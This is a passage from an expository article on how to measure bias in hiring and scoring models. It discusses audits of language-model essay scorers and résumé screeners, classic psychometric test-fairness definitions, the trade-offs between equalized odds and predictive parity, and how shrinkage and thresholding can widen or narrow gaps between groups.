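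The raters placed 43% of essays by writers of French, German, Italian and Spanish in the high band, compared with 22% of essays by writers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Gayed did not calculate the corresponding gap for the model. Instead, he compared essays that the raters had placed in the same band:

- Of the essays that the raters placed in the high band, the model put 86% of those by German speakers there, but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers.
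- Of the essays that the raters placed in the low band, the model moved 52% of those by the European group to a higher band, but only 34% of those by the East Asian group.

These are differences in true and false positive rates. The published tables don't show how many medium-band essays from each language the model moved up and how many it moved down, so the excess gap for the high band could be anywhere from about −1 to +11 percentage points in favour of the European group. If the errors on medium-band essays went up and down in the same proportions for both groups, the gap would be about +4 points. It is probably higher, because the model gave East Asian writers lower scores within every band.

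Gayed could rule out the mix of languages in the training essays as an explanation. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost the same number of these essays (56 and 52), yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. But the model may have been partly detecting real differences within the bands. Each band covers several scores, and European writers in the high band may have clustered near the top of it. The raters' original scores would help settle this, but the public dataset contains only the bands.

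Some evidence suggests that the pattern is not limited to Gemma. Gayed cites a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, who tested a version of GPT-3.5 on 880 essays from four of the same language groups. That model also overrated German speakers the most.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested nine general-purpose language models and Match Score, a product of the researchers' employer, Eightfold. The researchers used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, removed names and other personal details from the résumés, and counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above the model's median. For each model, they divided the lowest selection rate among racial groups by the highest. The result was 0.96 for Match Score, 0.77 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for DeepSeek R1, the highest ratio among the general-purpose models.

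The dataset records whether each candidate succeeded, for example by getting an interview or an offer. A ratio based on these labels could be calculated from each group's success rate alone, but the results tables give ratios only for the models. A ratio of 0.77 could therefore reflect a gap already present in the employers' decisions, a gap that GPT-4o added, or both.

The median rule also selected different shares of candidates depending on the model. It selected about 68% of both women and men with GPT-4o, but 52% of women and 56% of men with Llama 4 Maverick, presumably because many candidates had exactly the median score and the rule selects all of them. Ratios between groups' selection rates tend towards 1 as a rule selects more people, so the models' ratios are not directly comparable. Eightfold also has a commercial interest in the result, which makes the missing baseline more important.

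Like the companion interview study, *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses candidates who are equally qualified by design. Language models chose between pairs of résumés, so an unbiased model should select each group equally often. The models selected women more often than men. Results by race depended on whether the models could decline to choose. When they could, they selected White applicants for software engineering jobs more often than Black applicants, but not when they had to pick someone. The option to abstain is part of the decision rule, so an evaluator who tests one version can't assume that the result holds for the other.

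### Comparisons of scores alone

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, come closest to the method without using a decision rule. They used 21 questions from California's eighth-grade science test, each scored 0, 1 or 2. They calculated how far English learners' average fell below other students', both in the human scores and in scores from BERT, an older language model that they trained separately for each question. They also varied the share of English learners in the training data while keeping its size constant.

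The table gives medians across questions for the most informative comparisons.

| English learners' answers per question | Training data | Gap in human scores | Gap in model scores | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 | Real-world mix | 0.54 | 0.54 | 93% |
| About 1,000 | Real-world mix | 0.33 | 0.34 | 82% |
| About 200 | Real-world mix | 0.49 | 0.47 | 76% |
| About 200 | Half English learners | 0.49 | 0.37 | 76% |
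| About 200 | Only English learners | 0.49 | 0.14 | 54% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the models did not distort the gap when they had enough training data. The medians support this, but the significance tests add little. The middle group had only five questions, and with five pairs the test cannot give a p-value below 0.06, so it could not have found a significant distortion there, however large.

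The model in the last row, trained only on English learners, nearly closed the gap but scored barely half of the answers correctly. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better scoring, since a model that gave every student the same score would close the gap completely. The half-and-half model is more interesting because it narrowed the gap with no loss of median accuracy. Average scores don't show who crosses a cutoff, so it is unknown whether that would help English learners reach a particular score.

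In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores, on a scale from 1 to 6, for about 5,600 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. In separate sessions, they asked GPT-4o to guess each writer's gender and whether the writer was a native English speaker.

Gender made little difference to GPT-4o's scoring errors. Language background mattered more, but only for essays where GPT-4o had correctly identified it. On those essays, its scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.21 points more for non-native speakers than for native speakers. On the other essays, the average error was 0.04 points larger for native speakers.

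The figures measure the size of GPT-4o's errors, counting scores that are too high the same as scores that are too low, so they don't establish that GPT-4o penalises writers it identifies as non-native. The essays it identified as non-native also probably contained more unusual English, which could make them harder to score even if GPT-4o inferred nothing about the writer.

Results for one model and one set of essays may not carry over to others. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of studies published from 2022 to August 2025, found that agreement varied substantially between studies.

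Other audits use no human scores. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) compares matched résumés that differ only in cues to the applicant's identity. In one set of results for five language models, average salary figures for groups defined by race and gender differed from the model's overall average by up to 7.5%. This design can show that a name affects a model's output, and it needs no labels because the applicants' qualifications are the same. It can't detect whether a model undervalues the way one group writes or speaks, because the text stays the same when the name changes.

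*Invisible Filters* (2025) reports scores that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave to transcripts of interview answers from India and the United Kingdom. Both models' hireability scores differed significantly between the two countries. According to *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025), which summarises the work, the difference remained after the researchers swapped cues to gender, caste and region, and they attributed it to features of the language. Swapping these cues could not show whether the models undervalued Indian English or whether the answers differed in quality. Human ratings of the same transcripts would provide a baseline, provided that the raters did not also undervalue Indian English.

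## How does it relate to other definitions of fair selection?

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists who studied admissions and hiring tests proposed several definitions of fair selection. Like the excess gap, some of these definitions use the share of each group that a test selects and the share that would do well. In this research, the test score is the prediction, and later performance, such as college grades, is the label. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the definitions and matches many of them to ones that computer scientists introduced decades later under other names.

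### Thorndike's constant ratio

Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave an influential definition of test bias in 1966. Under her definition, a test is biased if a common regression line for predicting grades from test scores consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for one group. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of bias.

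Robert Thorndike, another psychologist, argued in 1971 that fairness depends on how an institution uses the scores, not on whether the groups share a regression line. He proposed that the institution select each group in proportion to the share of its members who would succeed. In *Bias in Selection*, Nancy Cole gives the example of two groups in which 50% and 80% would succeed. Their selection rates should then be in the ratio 50:80, such as 25% and 40%, or 5% and 8%. Psychologists call this the constant ratio model because the selection rate divided by the success rate is the same for both groups. It may require a different cutoff for each group.

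Cole also gives an example in which 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. The same regression line fits both groups. The minority group averages one standard deviation lower on the test and half a standard deviation lower in grades. Of the minority applicants, 31% would earn a passing grade, compared with 50% of the majority applicants. The first and third rows of this table give Cole's results, and the second follows from her assumptions.

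| Who gets the 100 places | Minority selected | Majority selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest test scores | 4.5% | 23.9% | 19.4 points |
| The highest actual grades | 10.4% | 22.4% | 12.0 points |
| Thorndike's model | 13.3% | 21.6% | 8.3 points |

The test is unbiased by Cleary's definition, yet selecting on test scores produces an excess gap of about 7 points in favour of the majority. Thorndike's model gives a smaller gap than selecting on the grades themselves would, because it bases its proportions on everyone who would pass (46% of all applicants), although there are places for only 20%.

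Among earlier criteria, the closest to Booth and colleagues' comparison is one that Marshall Jones proposed in 1973. Jones ranked applicants twice, by test score and by actual performance. If a group makes up the same proportion of the top n% on both lists, the test is fair "at position n". This is the same as an excess gap of zero under a top-k rule. Jones's stricter "general standard" requires the proportions to match at every n, so the two lines on a chart of both gaps at every quota would coincide. Hutchinson and Mitchell could not match Jones's or Thorndike's criteria to any of the standard fairness definitions in machine learning.

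### Ratio or difference?

The main objection to Thorndike's model is that the same decisions can be fair when it is applied to who gets selected and unfair when it is applied to who gets rejected. Suppose 50% of group 1 and 25% of group 2 would succeed, and an employer selects 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. The selection rate is 0.8 times the success rate in both groups, so the model counts the selections as fair. But the rejection rate is 1.2 times the failure rate in group 1 and about 1.07 times the failure rate in group 2, so the rejections are unfair to group 1 by the same standard.

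| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate ÷ success rate | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80 |
| Rejection rate ÷ failure rate | 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.20 | 0.80 / 0.75 = 1.07 |
| Selection rate − success rate | −10 points | −5 points |
| Rejection rate − failure rate | +10 points | +5 points |

The equal selection ratios suggest that the employer treats the groups alike, but the employer rejects 1.20 times as many people in group 1 as would fail, and only 1.07 times as many in group 2. Both rows describe the same decisions, since the employer rejects everyone it doesn't select.

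Cahan and Gamliel (2006), in *Definition and Measurement of Selection Bias*, trace the inconsistency to the fact that the rejection rate is 1 minus the selection rate. Subtracting two numbers from 1 changes the ratio between them but leaves the size of the difference alone. They therefore replace the constant ratio with a constant difference: the selection rate minus the success rate should be the same in both groups. If s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates and b₁ and b₂ the success rates, the condition is

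s₁ − b₁ = s₂ − b₂, or equivalently (s₁ − s₂) − (b₁ − b₂) = 0.

The left-hand side of the second equation is the excess gap, with success as the label. In the example it is 20 − 25 = −5 points, because group 1's selection rate is 10 points below its success rate, while group 2's is only 5 points below. Counting rejections instead changes the sign to +5 but leads to the same conclusion. If the employer still selected 40% of group 1, it would have to select 15% of group 2 to satisfy the condition.

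A constant difference can be impossible to achieve when places are scarce. If 50% of group 1 and 5% of group 2 would succeed, and the employer selects 40% of group 1, a constant difference requires selecting −5% of group 2. A constant ratio requires selecting 4%, which is possible. A constant ratio can also be impossible to achieve, though, when places are plentiful. If 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 would succeed, and the employer selects 60% of group 2, the ratio requires selecting 120% of group 1.

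The choice between ratio and difference matters only if the number of places differs from the number of people who would succeed. When the two numbers are equal, a constant ratio has to be 1 and a constant difference has to be 0, since any other value would fill too many places or too few. Both conditions then require each group's selection rate to equal its success rate. Booth and colleagues' comparison works this way because it applies one quota to the labels and the predictions, so both lists have the same length. When the two numbers differ, Thorndike's ratios can match for both selection and rejection only if the groups have the same success rate, as Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick found in 1976.

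### What counts as success?

Thorndike's model is very sensitive to the choice of which grade counts as success. *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* proves that, under the usual assumptions about how scores and performance are distributed, any disparity between a minority and a majority can fit the model if acceptable performance is defined suitably.

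For Cole's example, the table gives the share of each group that would reach each of four possible standards, and the ratio of selection rates that Thorndike's model would require for each standard.

| Lowest grade that counts as success | Minority | Majority | Required ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below the majority's average | 69% | 84% | 0.82 |
| The majority's average | 31% | 50% | 0.62 |
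| 0.76 standard deviations above it | 10.4% | 22.4% | 0.46 |
| 2.8 standard deviations above it | 0.05% | 0.26% | 0.19 |

Selection by test score admitted 4.5% of minority applicants and 23.9% of majority applicants, a ratio of 0.19. A college could defend this result by defining success as grades so high that only about one majority applicant in 400 would earn them, while a critic could condemn it by counting nearly every grade as a success.

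The *Note* proposes a rule that removes this freedom. If an institution can accept X% of all applicants, acceptable performance is the level that X% of all applicants could reach. In Cole's example the institution can accept 20%, and the third row of the table gives the corresponding grade. Thorndike's model then requires selection rates of 10.4% and 22.4%, the same rates that selecting on the grades themselves would produce. Under this rule, satisfying Thorndike, satisfying Jones at that position and having an excess gap of zero are equivalent.

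The sensitivity returns when labels are yes/no and the number of places differs from the number of people labelled "yes". The label-based gap then depends partly on where someone drew the line between "yes" and "no". An evaluator who has the underlying grades or ratings should rank people by those instead.

### Objections from Cole and from Hunter and Schmidt

Cole thought Thorndike had moved in the right direction but was counting the wrong people. Thorndike's ratio compares how many people an institution selects from a group with how many would succeed, but the people selected may not be the ones who would succeed. Cole was concerned with the applicants who could succeed. In her example, about 27% of the minority applicants who could pass would get a place under Thorndike's model, compared with 33% of the majority applicants who could pass.

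Cole proposed that people who could succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group. Computer scientists now call this equality of opportunity, and it means equal true positive rates. In the example, it requires selecting 16.4% of the minority and 20.9% of the majority, which gives each applicant who could pass a 32% chance of selection. The gap in selection rates is then 4.5 points, compared with 12.0 under selection by grades, so a procedure that meets Cole's definition has an excess gap of about −7.5 points.

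Cole's model also requires an institution to select more people from a group when its test predicts that group's performance badly. She considered this an advantage, because the institution chose the test and applicants shouldn't suffer for the test's failings. In the five situations she examined, the model slightly lowered the share of selected applicants who would succeed, compared with choosing the applicants most likely to succeed. The two largest drops were from 88% to 81% and from 81% to 75%.

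In 1976, John Hunter and Frank Schmidt connected the competing definitions to two ethical positions, individualism and proportional representation, and treated Thorndike's model as a form of group quota. In Cole's example, Thorndike's model admits a minority applicant who has a 53% chance of passing and rejects a majority applicant whose chance is just under 67%. An individualist, who thinks places should go to the applicants with the best prospects, will find that unfair however well the group totals match, while a supporter of proportional representation will care more about the totals.

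The same objection applies to defining fairness as an excess gap of zero. It is weaker against using the gap to detect bias, because that doesn't require anyone to fill places by quota. *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, a report by the US Federal Aviation Administration, notes that Hunter and Schmidt could not agree even with each other on a definition of test fairness.

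The report compares Thorndike's ratio with equal true positive rates and with equal success rates among the people selected. It simulated 100 samples of 1,000 people and randomly assigned 100 people in each sample to the minority. Since both groups came from the same population, any difference between them was due to chance. On all three measures, the two groups had the same value on average, but their values typically differed by about 5% in a single sample. The report found no compelling statistical reason to prefer any of the measures and said the choice depends on the testing agency's goals.

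### Errors that cancel

Cole's objection to Thorndike also reveals the main blind spot of the excess gap. Compared with the labels, a model's decisions divide each group into people it rightly selects (TP), wrongly selects (FP), wrongly rejects (FN) and rightly rejects. Write each as a share of the whole group. Then:

- selection rate under the predictions = TP + FP
- selection rate under the labels = TP + FN
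- change in the selection rate = (TP + FP) − (TP + FN) = FP − FN

Wang and colleagues use this identity to split the excess gap into two kinds of error. Since TP cancels out, the excess gap depends only on the balance between wrongful selections and wrongful rejections. Wrongful rejections in a group don't change the excess gap if the model makes equally many wrongful selections in that group.

Suppose the true labels would select 200 of the 1,000 people in group 1 and 100 of the 1,000 in group 2, and the predictions select the same numbers. The gap in selection rates is 10 percentage points in both cases, so the excess gap is zero. But only 120 of the people selected by the predictions in group 1, and 40 of those in group 2, also qualify under the labels.

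| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the labels | 200 | 100 |
| Selected by the predictions | 200 | 100 |
| Rightly selected | 120 | 40 |
| Wrongly selected | 80 | 60 |
| Wrongly rejected | 80 | 60 |
| True positive rate | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A qualified person has a 60% chance of selection in group 1 and a 40% chance in group 2. This could easily happen if the software handled recordings from group 2 less accurately, since noise pushes some qualified people below the cutoff and some unqualified people above it. In group 2, the 60 people wrongly selected offset the 60 wrongly rejected in the total, but this doesn't help those who were rejected.

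*Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) gives an extreme example in which half of each group qualifies. A model classifies everyone in one group correctly and everyone in the other incorrectly, so it selects half of each group. The groups have equal qualification rates and equal selection rates, but the difference in accuracy between them is as large as possible.

Yeom and Tschantz call a gap in decisions "disparity amplification" when it is larger than the gap in the construct. If the labels match the construct, testing for it means checking whether the prediction-based gap is larger than the label-based gap, regardless of which group each gap favors. They intend the test to identify unfair models, and say that a model that passes is not necessarily fair.

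Tay and colleagues likewise warn that predictions can be biased even when the difference between two groups' score distributions is unchanged. They suggest comparing people from different groups who have the same label, at several levels of the label. In the example with 2,000 people, this would reveal the difference between 60% and 40%. But each level needs enough people from each group. Fitting a regression between labels and predictions in each group avoids dividing people into levels, though differences in the groups' sizes and averages can still affect the statistical tests.

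"Treatment equality", another bias measure that Booth and colleagues list, also misses errors that cancel out. It requires the ratio of wrongful rejections to wrongful selections to be the same in each group. When the labels and the predictions select the same total number of people, the two kinds of error are equally common overall, so a ratio that is the same in both groups must be 1. Each group's selection rate is then the same under the predictions as under the labels, and the excess gap is zero. Adding treatment equality to an audit with a fixed quota would therefore not help detect cancelling errors.

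### Why equal error rates shrink the gap

Checking error rates in each group solves the problem of cancelling errors, and a natural standard is that the rates should be equal across groups. Machine learning researchers call this standard equalized odds. It requires that people with the same label have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. Petersen and Novick had already considered it in 1976.

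It conflicts with an excess gap of zero. Let m be the share of qualified people whom the model rejects, and f the share of unqualified people whom it selects, with both the same in each group. If the labels select a share t of a group, the predictions select

p = (1 − m)t + f(1 − t) = f + (1 − m − f)t.

The first term, f, is the same for both groups and disappears when one group's rate is subtracted from the other's:

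p₁ − p₂ = (1 − m − f)(t₁ − t₂).

If both groups have the same false negative rate m and false positive rate f, the gap between their selection rates based on predictions equals the label-based gap, t₁ − t₂, multiplied by 1 − m − f. The excess gap is therefore −(m + f)(t₁ − t₂).

Suppose again that decisions based on the labels select 200 of 1,000 people in group 1 and 100 of 1,000 in group 2. Suppose also that the model rejects 34% of qualified people and selects 6% of unqualified people in both groups. It then selects 180 people from group 1 (132 qualified and 48 unqualified) and 120 from group 2 (66 qualified and 54 unqualified). The gap in selection rates shrinks from 10 points to 6 because it is multiplied by 1 − 0.34 − 0.06 = 0.60, so the excess gap is −4 points.

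This is because group 2 has more unqualified members, to whom the 6% applies, and fewer qualified members for the model to miss. If the model's decisions are no better than a lottery, m + f equals 1 and the gap disappears. If they are worse than a lottery, the factor is negative and the gap reverses. Yeom and Tschantz prove that equalized odds can never make a gap larger, even with more than two possible outcomes.

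Booth and colleagues list equalized odds among their bias measures, alongside the comparison with label-based decisions. A model can meet both standards only if label-based decisions select the groups at equal rates or the model makes no errors.

Because of this conflict, a negative excess gap can look like favouritism even when a model gives equally qualified people the same chance in both groups. In the example, 20 places move from group 1 to group 2, but in either group a qualified person has a 66% chance of a place and an unqualified person has a 6% chance. To restore the label-based gap while selecting the same qualified people, the model would have to select 68 unqualified people from group 1 and 34 from group 2. This would give unqualified people an 8.5% chance in group 1 and a 3.8% chance in group 2.

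The same conflict arose in Wang and Russakovsky's test of COMPAS, where bias amplification was near zero but false positive rates differed by race. The program could not have had both a zero excess gap and equal error rates, because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed and the predictions were imperfect.

### Demographic parity and predictive parity

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates and ignores the labels. A model that satisfies it has an excess gap equal to minus the label-based gap, so the excess gap is zero only if the label-based gap is zero. Yeom and Tschantz show that the accuracy of such a model, averaged over the two groups, can be at most 1 minus half the gap in the construct. For a gap of 10 points, the maximum is 95%.

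Predictive parity starts from the people whom the model selects and asks how many of them qualify. Robert Linn introduced the criterion in 1973, without advocating it, as an equal share of qualified people among those selected from each group. Yeom and Tschantz use a stricter version that also requires an equal share of qualified people among those rejected. Call these shares v and w. The argument for equalized odds then works with labels and predictions swapped:

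t₁ − t₂ = (v − w)(p₁ − p₂).

Since v − w is at most 1, the prediction-based gap is at least as large as the label-based gap. An imperfect model that satisfies the strict version widens any gap in the labels.

The next table compares three possible models for the groups of 1,000 in which 200 and 100 people qualify. Each model selects 300 people, of whom 198 qualify, so all three are equally accurate overall. Each cell gives the value for group 1, then the value for group 2.

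| | Equalized odds | Zero excess gap | Strict predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People selected | 180, 120 | 200, 100 | 233, 67 |
| Qualified people selected | 132, 66 | 132, 66 | 154, 44 |
| True positive rate | 66%, 66% | 66%, 66% | 77%, 44% |
| False positive rate | 6%, 6% | 8.5%, 3.8% | 9.9%, 2.5% |
| Share of those selected who qualify | 73%, 55% | 66%, 66% | 66%, 66% |
| Share of those rejected who qualify | 8.3%, 3.9% | 8.5%, 3.8% | 6%, 6% |
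| Prediction-based gap | 6 points | 10 points | 16.7 points |

The model in the middle column satisfies both Cole's criterion and Linn's. Thorndike's ratio is a group's selection rate divided by its qualification rate. This equals the group's true positive rate, which Cole requires to be the same across groups, divided by the share of its selected members who qualify, which Linn requires to be the same. Any model that satisfies both Cole's and Linn's criteria therefore also satisfies Thorndike's. A model can satisfy Thorndike's criterion without satisfying the other two, as in the example with true positive rates of 0.60 and 0.40.

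Strict predictive parity puts almost no limit on how far a gap can widen. Yeom and Tschantz construct a model that selects nearly everyone in one group and nearly no one in the other. In the same two groups, it would select almost all of group 1, of whom 20% qualify, and a few people from group 2, chosen so that 20% of them qualify too. In each group, about 10% of the people it rejects would qualify. The model therefore satisfies strict predictive parity, although the gap between the groups has grown from 10 points to nearly 100.

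Booth and colleagues also list "predictive parity", but they define it as an equal chance of selection across groups "using ground truth and predictions". This terse definition seems closer to comparing selection rates under labels and predictions than to Linn's criterion. A reader who took the term in its usual sense could conclude that a model with predictive parity leaves the label-based gap unchanged, when the strict version changes it.

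Richard Darlington found the same ordering in 1971, using correlations instead of selection rates. His criteria specify how strongly group membership may correlate with the test score. Suppose later performance has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with the test score.

| Darlington's version of | Permitted correlation between group and test score |
|---|---|
| Cleary's definition | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 |
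| Thorndike's constant ratio | 0.2 |
| No link between group and score among people who perform equally well | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

When the variables follow normal distributions, Cleary's definition corresponds to a condition like strict predictive parity, and the third row corresponds to equalized odds. The first three values are equal only if the test predicts performance perfectly or the groups perform equally well. Thorndike's value always lies between the other two, but Darlington was unimpressed by this middle position, remarking that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". Cleary's definition permits a larger correlation between test score and group membership as the test gets worse at predicting performance. If the test's correlation with performance were only 0.15, the required value would be 1.33, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed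 1.

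## Why can a model widen or narrow a gap without favouring a group?

A good model's predictions vary less than the true labels. This alone can change the gap between two groups' selection rates. The gap widens if the predictions keep a larger share of the difference between the groups than of the variation within them, and narrows if they keep a smaller share.

### Why predictions vary less than labels

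If a model has no information about the applicants, it minimizes its average squared error by predicting the average label for everyone. Better information spreads the predictions out, but they become as spread out as the labels only if the model makes no errors.

Define a person's best guess as the average label of everyone with the same features. The label is then the best guess plus an error. The two parts are uncorrelated, since any correlation could be used to improve the guess, so their variances add up:

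variance of labels = variance of best guesses + variance of errors

The standard deviation of the best guesses is therefore r times that of the labels, where r is the correlation between the guesses and the labels. If r is 0.5, the best guesses have half the spread of the labels.

*Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (2026) describes how ordinary least-squares regression pulls predictions towards the overall average because it minimises squared error. As a result, the average prediction for people with the same true outcome is wrong. If the correlation (r) between predictions and labels is 0.5, people whose labels are two standard deviations above average get predictions that are, on average, only half a standard deviation above it.

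### When the gap widens and when it narrows

Suppose the predictions keep a fraction K of the difference between the two groups' average labels and a fraction L of the spread within each group. Cohen's d is the difference in averages divided by the within-group spread, so d for the predictions is K/L times d for the labels.

A top-k rule uses only the ranking. Stretching or shrinking all predictions by the same factor changes K and L equally and doesn't change the ranking. If scores are normally distributed with the same variance in each group, the selection rates depend only on the quota, the group sizes and d, and the gap between the rates grows with d. The gap therefore widens when K is larger than L and narrows when K is smaller.

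Take two groups of 1,000 people whose labels differ by d = 0.3, and a rule that selects the top 10%, or 200 people. Compare two imaginary predictors:

- **Best guesses.** The features reveal each person's group, as vocal pitch often reveals sex, so the average prediction in each group equals the average label (K = 1). The correlation with the labels within each group is 0.5, so the spread is halved (L = 0.5) and d doubles to 0.6.
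- **Noisy copies.** Each score is the person's label plus random noise, with a reliability of 0.5. The noise cancels out in the averages (K = 1) but increases the spread (L = 1.41), so d falls to 0.21.

| | Labels | Best guesses | Noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from group 1 | 12.6% | 14.9% | 11.8% |
| Selected from group 2 | 7.4% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
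| Excess gap | | +4.6 points | −1.6 points |
| True positive rate, groups 1 and 2 | | 40%, 22% | 48%, 47% |
| Share of those selected whom the labels would also select, groups 1 and 2 | | 34%, 32% | 51%, 42% |

Noisy copies vary more than the labels, so they are poor forecasts unless adjusted. Moving each score about halfway towards the overall average would correct this without changing anyone's rank. K would then be about 0.5 and L about 0.71, and the gap would still narrow. *Shrink Responsibly* (2026) warns economists about the fall in K, noting that estimates pulled towards a common average generally understate how much the quantity of interest varies with other characteristics.

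Both predictors treat the groups alike, but in different senses. Regardless of group, people with the same best guess have the same average label, and people with the same label get the same noisy copy on average. Best guesses divide d by r, as in Darlington's version of Cleary's definition, and noisy copies multiply d by r, as in his version of equalized odds.

Real models may not match either case. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) simulates models that predict how much a treatment will help each person. Their predictions are right on average across the whole population, but too low for the larger group and too high for the smaller one. K can therefore differ from 1 even when a model looks unbiased overall.

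The assumption of equal variances matters too. Suppose two equally large groups have the same distribution of labels, but the best guesses have a correlation of 0.5 with the labels in the first group and 0.4 in the second. The second group's predictions then vary less, so fewer of its members rank at the top. A top-10% rule selects 12.5% of the first group and 7.5% of the second, even though both groups have the same average label and the same average prediction. Selecting the top half would produce no gap.

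### A rough check against the interview study

In the interview study by Booth and colleagues, d for hireability was −0.11 in the labels and −0.37 in the predictions, where negative values mean women scored higher. The correlation between predictions and labels was 0.43. If the software had preserved the difference in averages and its predictions had behaved like the best guesses above, d would have been −0.11 / 0.43, or about −0.26. Shrinkage could therefore explain most of the apparent exaggeration.

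The same calculation for the other traits gives mixed results. The table leaves out agreeableness, which the software could not predict.

| Trait | d, labels | Correlation | d expected from shrinkage | d, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.13 | 0.34 | −0.38 | −0.39 |
| Emotional stability | 0.36 | 0.31 | 1.16 | 0.66 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.34 | 0.33 | −1.03 | −0.61 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.49 |
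| Perceived intelligence | −0.06 | 0.40 | −0.15 | −0.29 |
| Hireability | −0.11 | 0.43 | −0.26 | −0.37 |

Shrinkage explains almost all of the result for openness. For emotional stability and conscientiousness, the predictions differ less between the sexes than expected, which suggests that the software preserved only part of the difference in averages. For the last three traits, the predictions differ more than expected, so the software may have enlarged the difference in averages, which shrinkage cannot do.

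These comparisons are imprecise, partly because dividing a small d by the correlation also magnifies its sampling error. For hireability, the part that shrinkage doesn't explain is −0.11, with a standard error of roughly 0.2, so it could easily be due to chance. The spread of the predictions is also uncertain, because Booth and colleagues report only the ranges, which were about half as wide for the predictions as for the labels. Halving the spread would give an expected d of −0.22 instead of −0.26.

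The estimate also applies to the 51 places in the top 10%. If scores are normally distributed, a d of −0.11 would give women 34 places and men 17, and a d of −0.26 would give women 37 and men 14. Shrinkage alone would move about three places from men to women, compared with the four that moved in the reconstruction of the study's results.

If papers published each group's average and standard deviation, for both labels and predictions, readers could calculate K and L directly. Cohen's d alone doesn't show whether the difference between the groups grew or the spread within them shrank.

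### What thresholding adds

Predictions lose more spread when the labels are yes/no, because the labels are all 0 or 1 while the predicted probabilities may all lie near 0.5. In Plecko and Bareinboim's hiring example, every woman has a predicted probability of 0.49 and every man has one of 0.51. These predictions keep the whole difference between the groups but none of the variation within them (K = 1, L = 0). A cutoff of 0.5 could therefore widen the gap from 2 points to 100.

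Plecko and Bareinboim separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the cutoff. They define a person's margin complement as the decision, written as 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability. A man with a probability of 0.51 is hired, so his margin complement is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49. A woman with a probability of 0.49 is rejected, so hers is 0 − 0.49 = −0.49. For any two groups:

gap in decisions = gap in average probabilities + gap in average margin complements

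If the average probability in each group equals the share of "yes" labels, the first term is the label-based gap and the second is the excess gap. In the example, they are 2 and 98 points. Thresholding can also narrow a gap. If the probabilities were 0.60 for women and 0.90 for men, the company would hire everyone, and a 30-point gap would disappear.

Plecko and Bareinboim then divide both terms by causal pathway. A protected attribute such as sex may affect the outcome directly or through something else, such as education. It may also be associated with the outcome through a background factor, such as age. The total can hide changes that go in opposite directions, as this variant of their hiring example shows:

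| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a PhD | 50% | 60% |
| Past chance of being hired without a PhD | 20% | 25% |
| Past chance of being hired with a PhD | 70% | 75% |
| Hired in the past | 45% | 55% |
| Hired by a cutoff of 50% | 50% | 60% |

The gap is 10 points both before and after, so the excess gap is zero. In the past, 5 points came from men's higher chance of being hired at the same level of education, and 5 came from their higher share of PhDs. The cutoff selects everyone with a PhD and nobody else, which removes the 5 points of direct advantage and raises the effect of education from 5 points to 10.

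Plecko and Bareinboim applied the method to COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending. Race had no statistically clear direct effect on recorded reoffending, but it had one on the program's scores. Thresholding at 50% contributed to the disparity along all three pathways. Wang and Russakovsky had found almost no bias amplification in COMPAS, but they compared only total rates, in which such contributions can cancel out. They attribute their result to the program's calibration by group, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in each group. But calibration alone doesn't guarantee a small excess gap, as the hiring example shows.

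The division by pathway assumes a causal diagram with no hidden common causes, which cannot be confirmed from the data. The simpler division into probabilities and margin complements does not require this assumption.

### Research on bias amplification

Plecko and Bareinboim call a widened gap "bias amplification", a term that machine learning researchers had already used for several years. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained software to recognise activities in photographs and who was performing them. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training photographs of cooking, but in only 16% of the software's predictions. Across 212 activities, the average imbalance between men and women grew by 5 percentage points. The researchers note that such software relies on correlations when a photograph offers little evidence for a judgement. This resembles the shrinkage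 mechanism, in which the group average has more influence on a prediction when the features provide little information about the individual.

Their measure calculates what share of the photographs classified as cooking show men, so mistakes about a person's gender affect the result. For example, Wang and Russakovsky found that men's share of the photographs with a keyboard rose from 70% in the labels to 83% in the predictions, even though the software detected keyboards in fewer photographs of men than the labels recorded. The amplification appeared to come from the gender classifier. The excess gap avoids this problem because it uses each person's recorded group.

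Later researchers have used the same term for different quantities:

- Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, measure how much a model over-predicts one class, without comparing groups of people.
- Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, compare the gap in error between groups under one shared model with the gap under separate models for each group.
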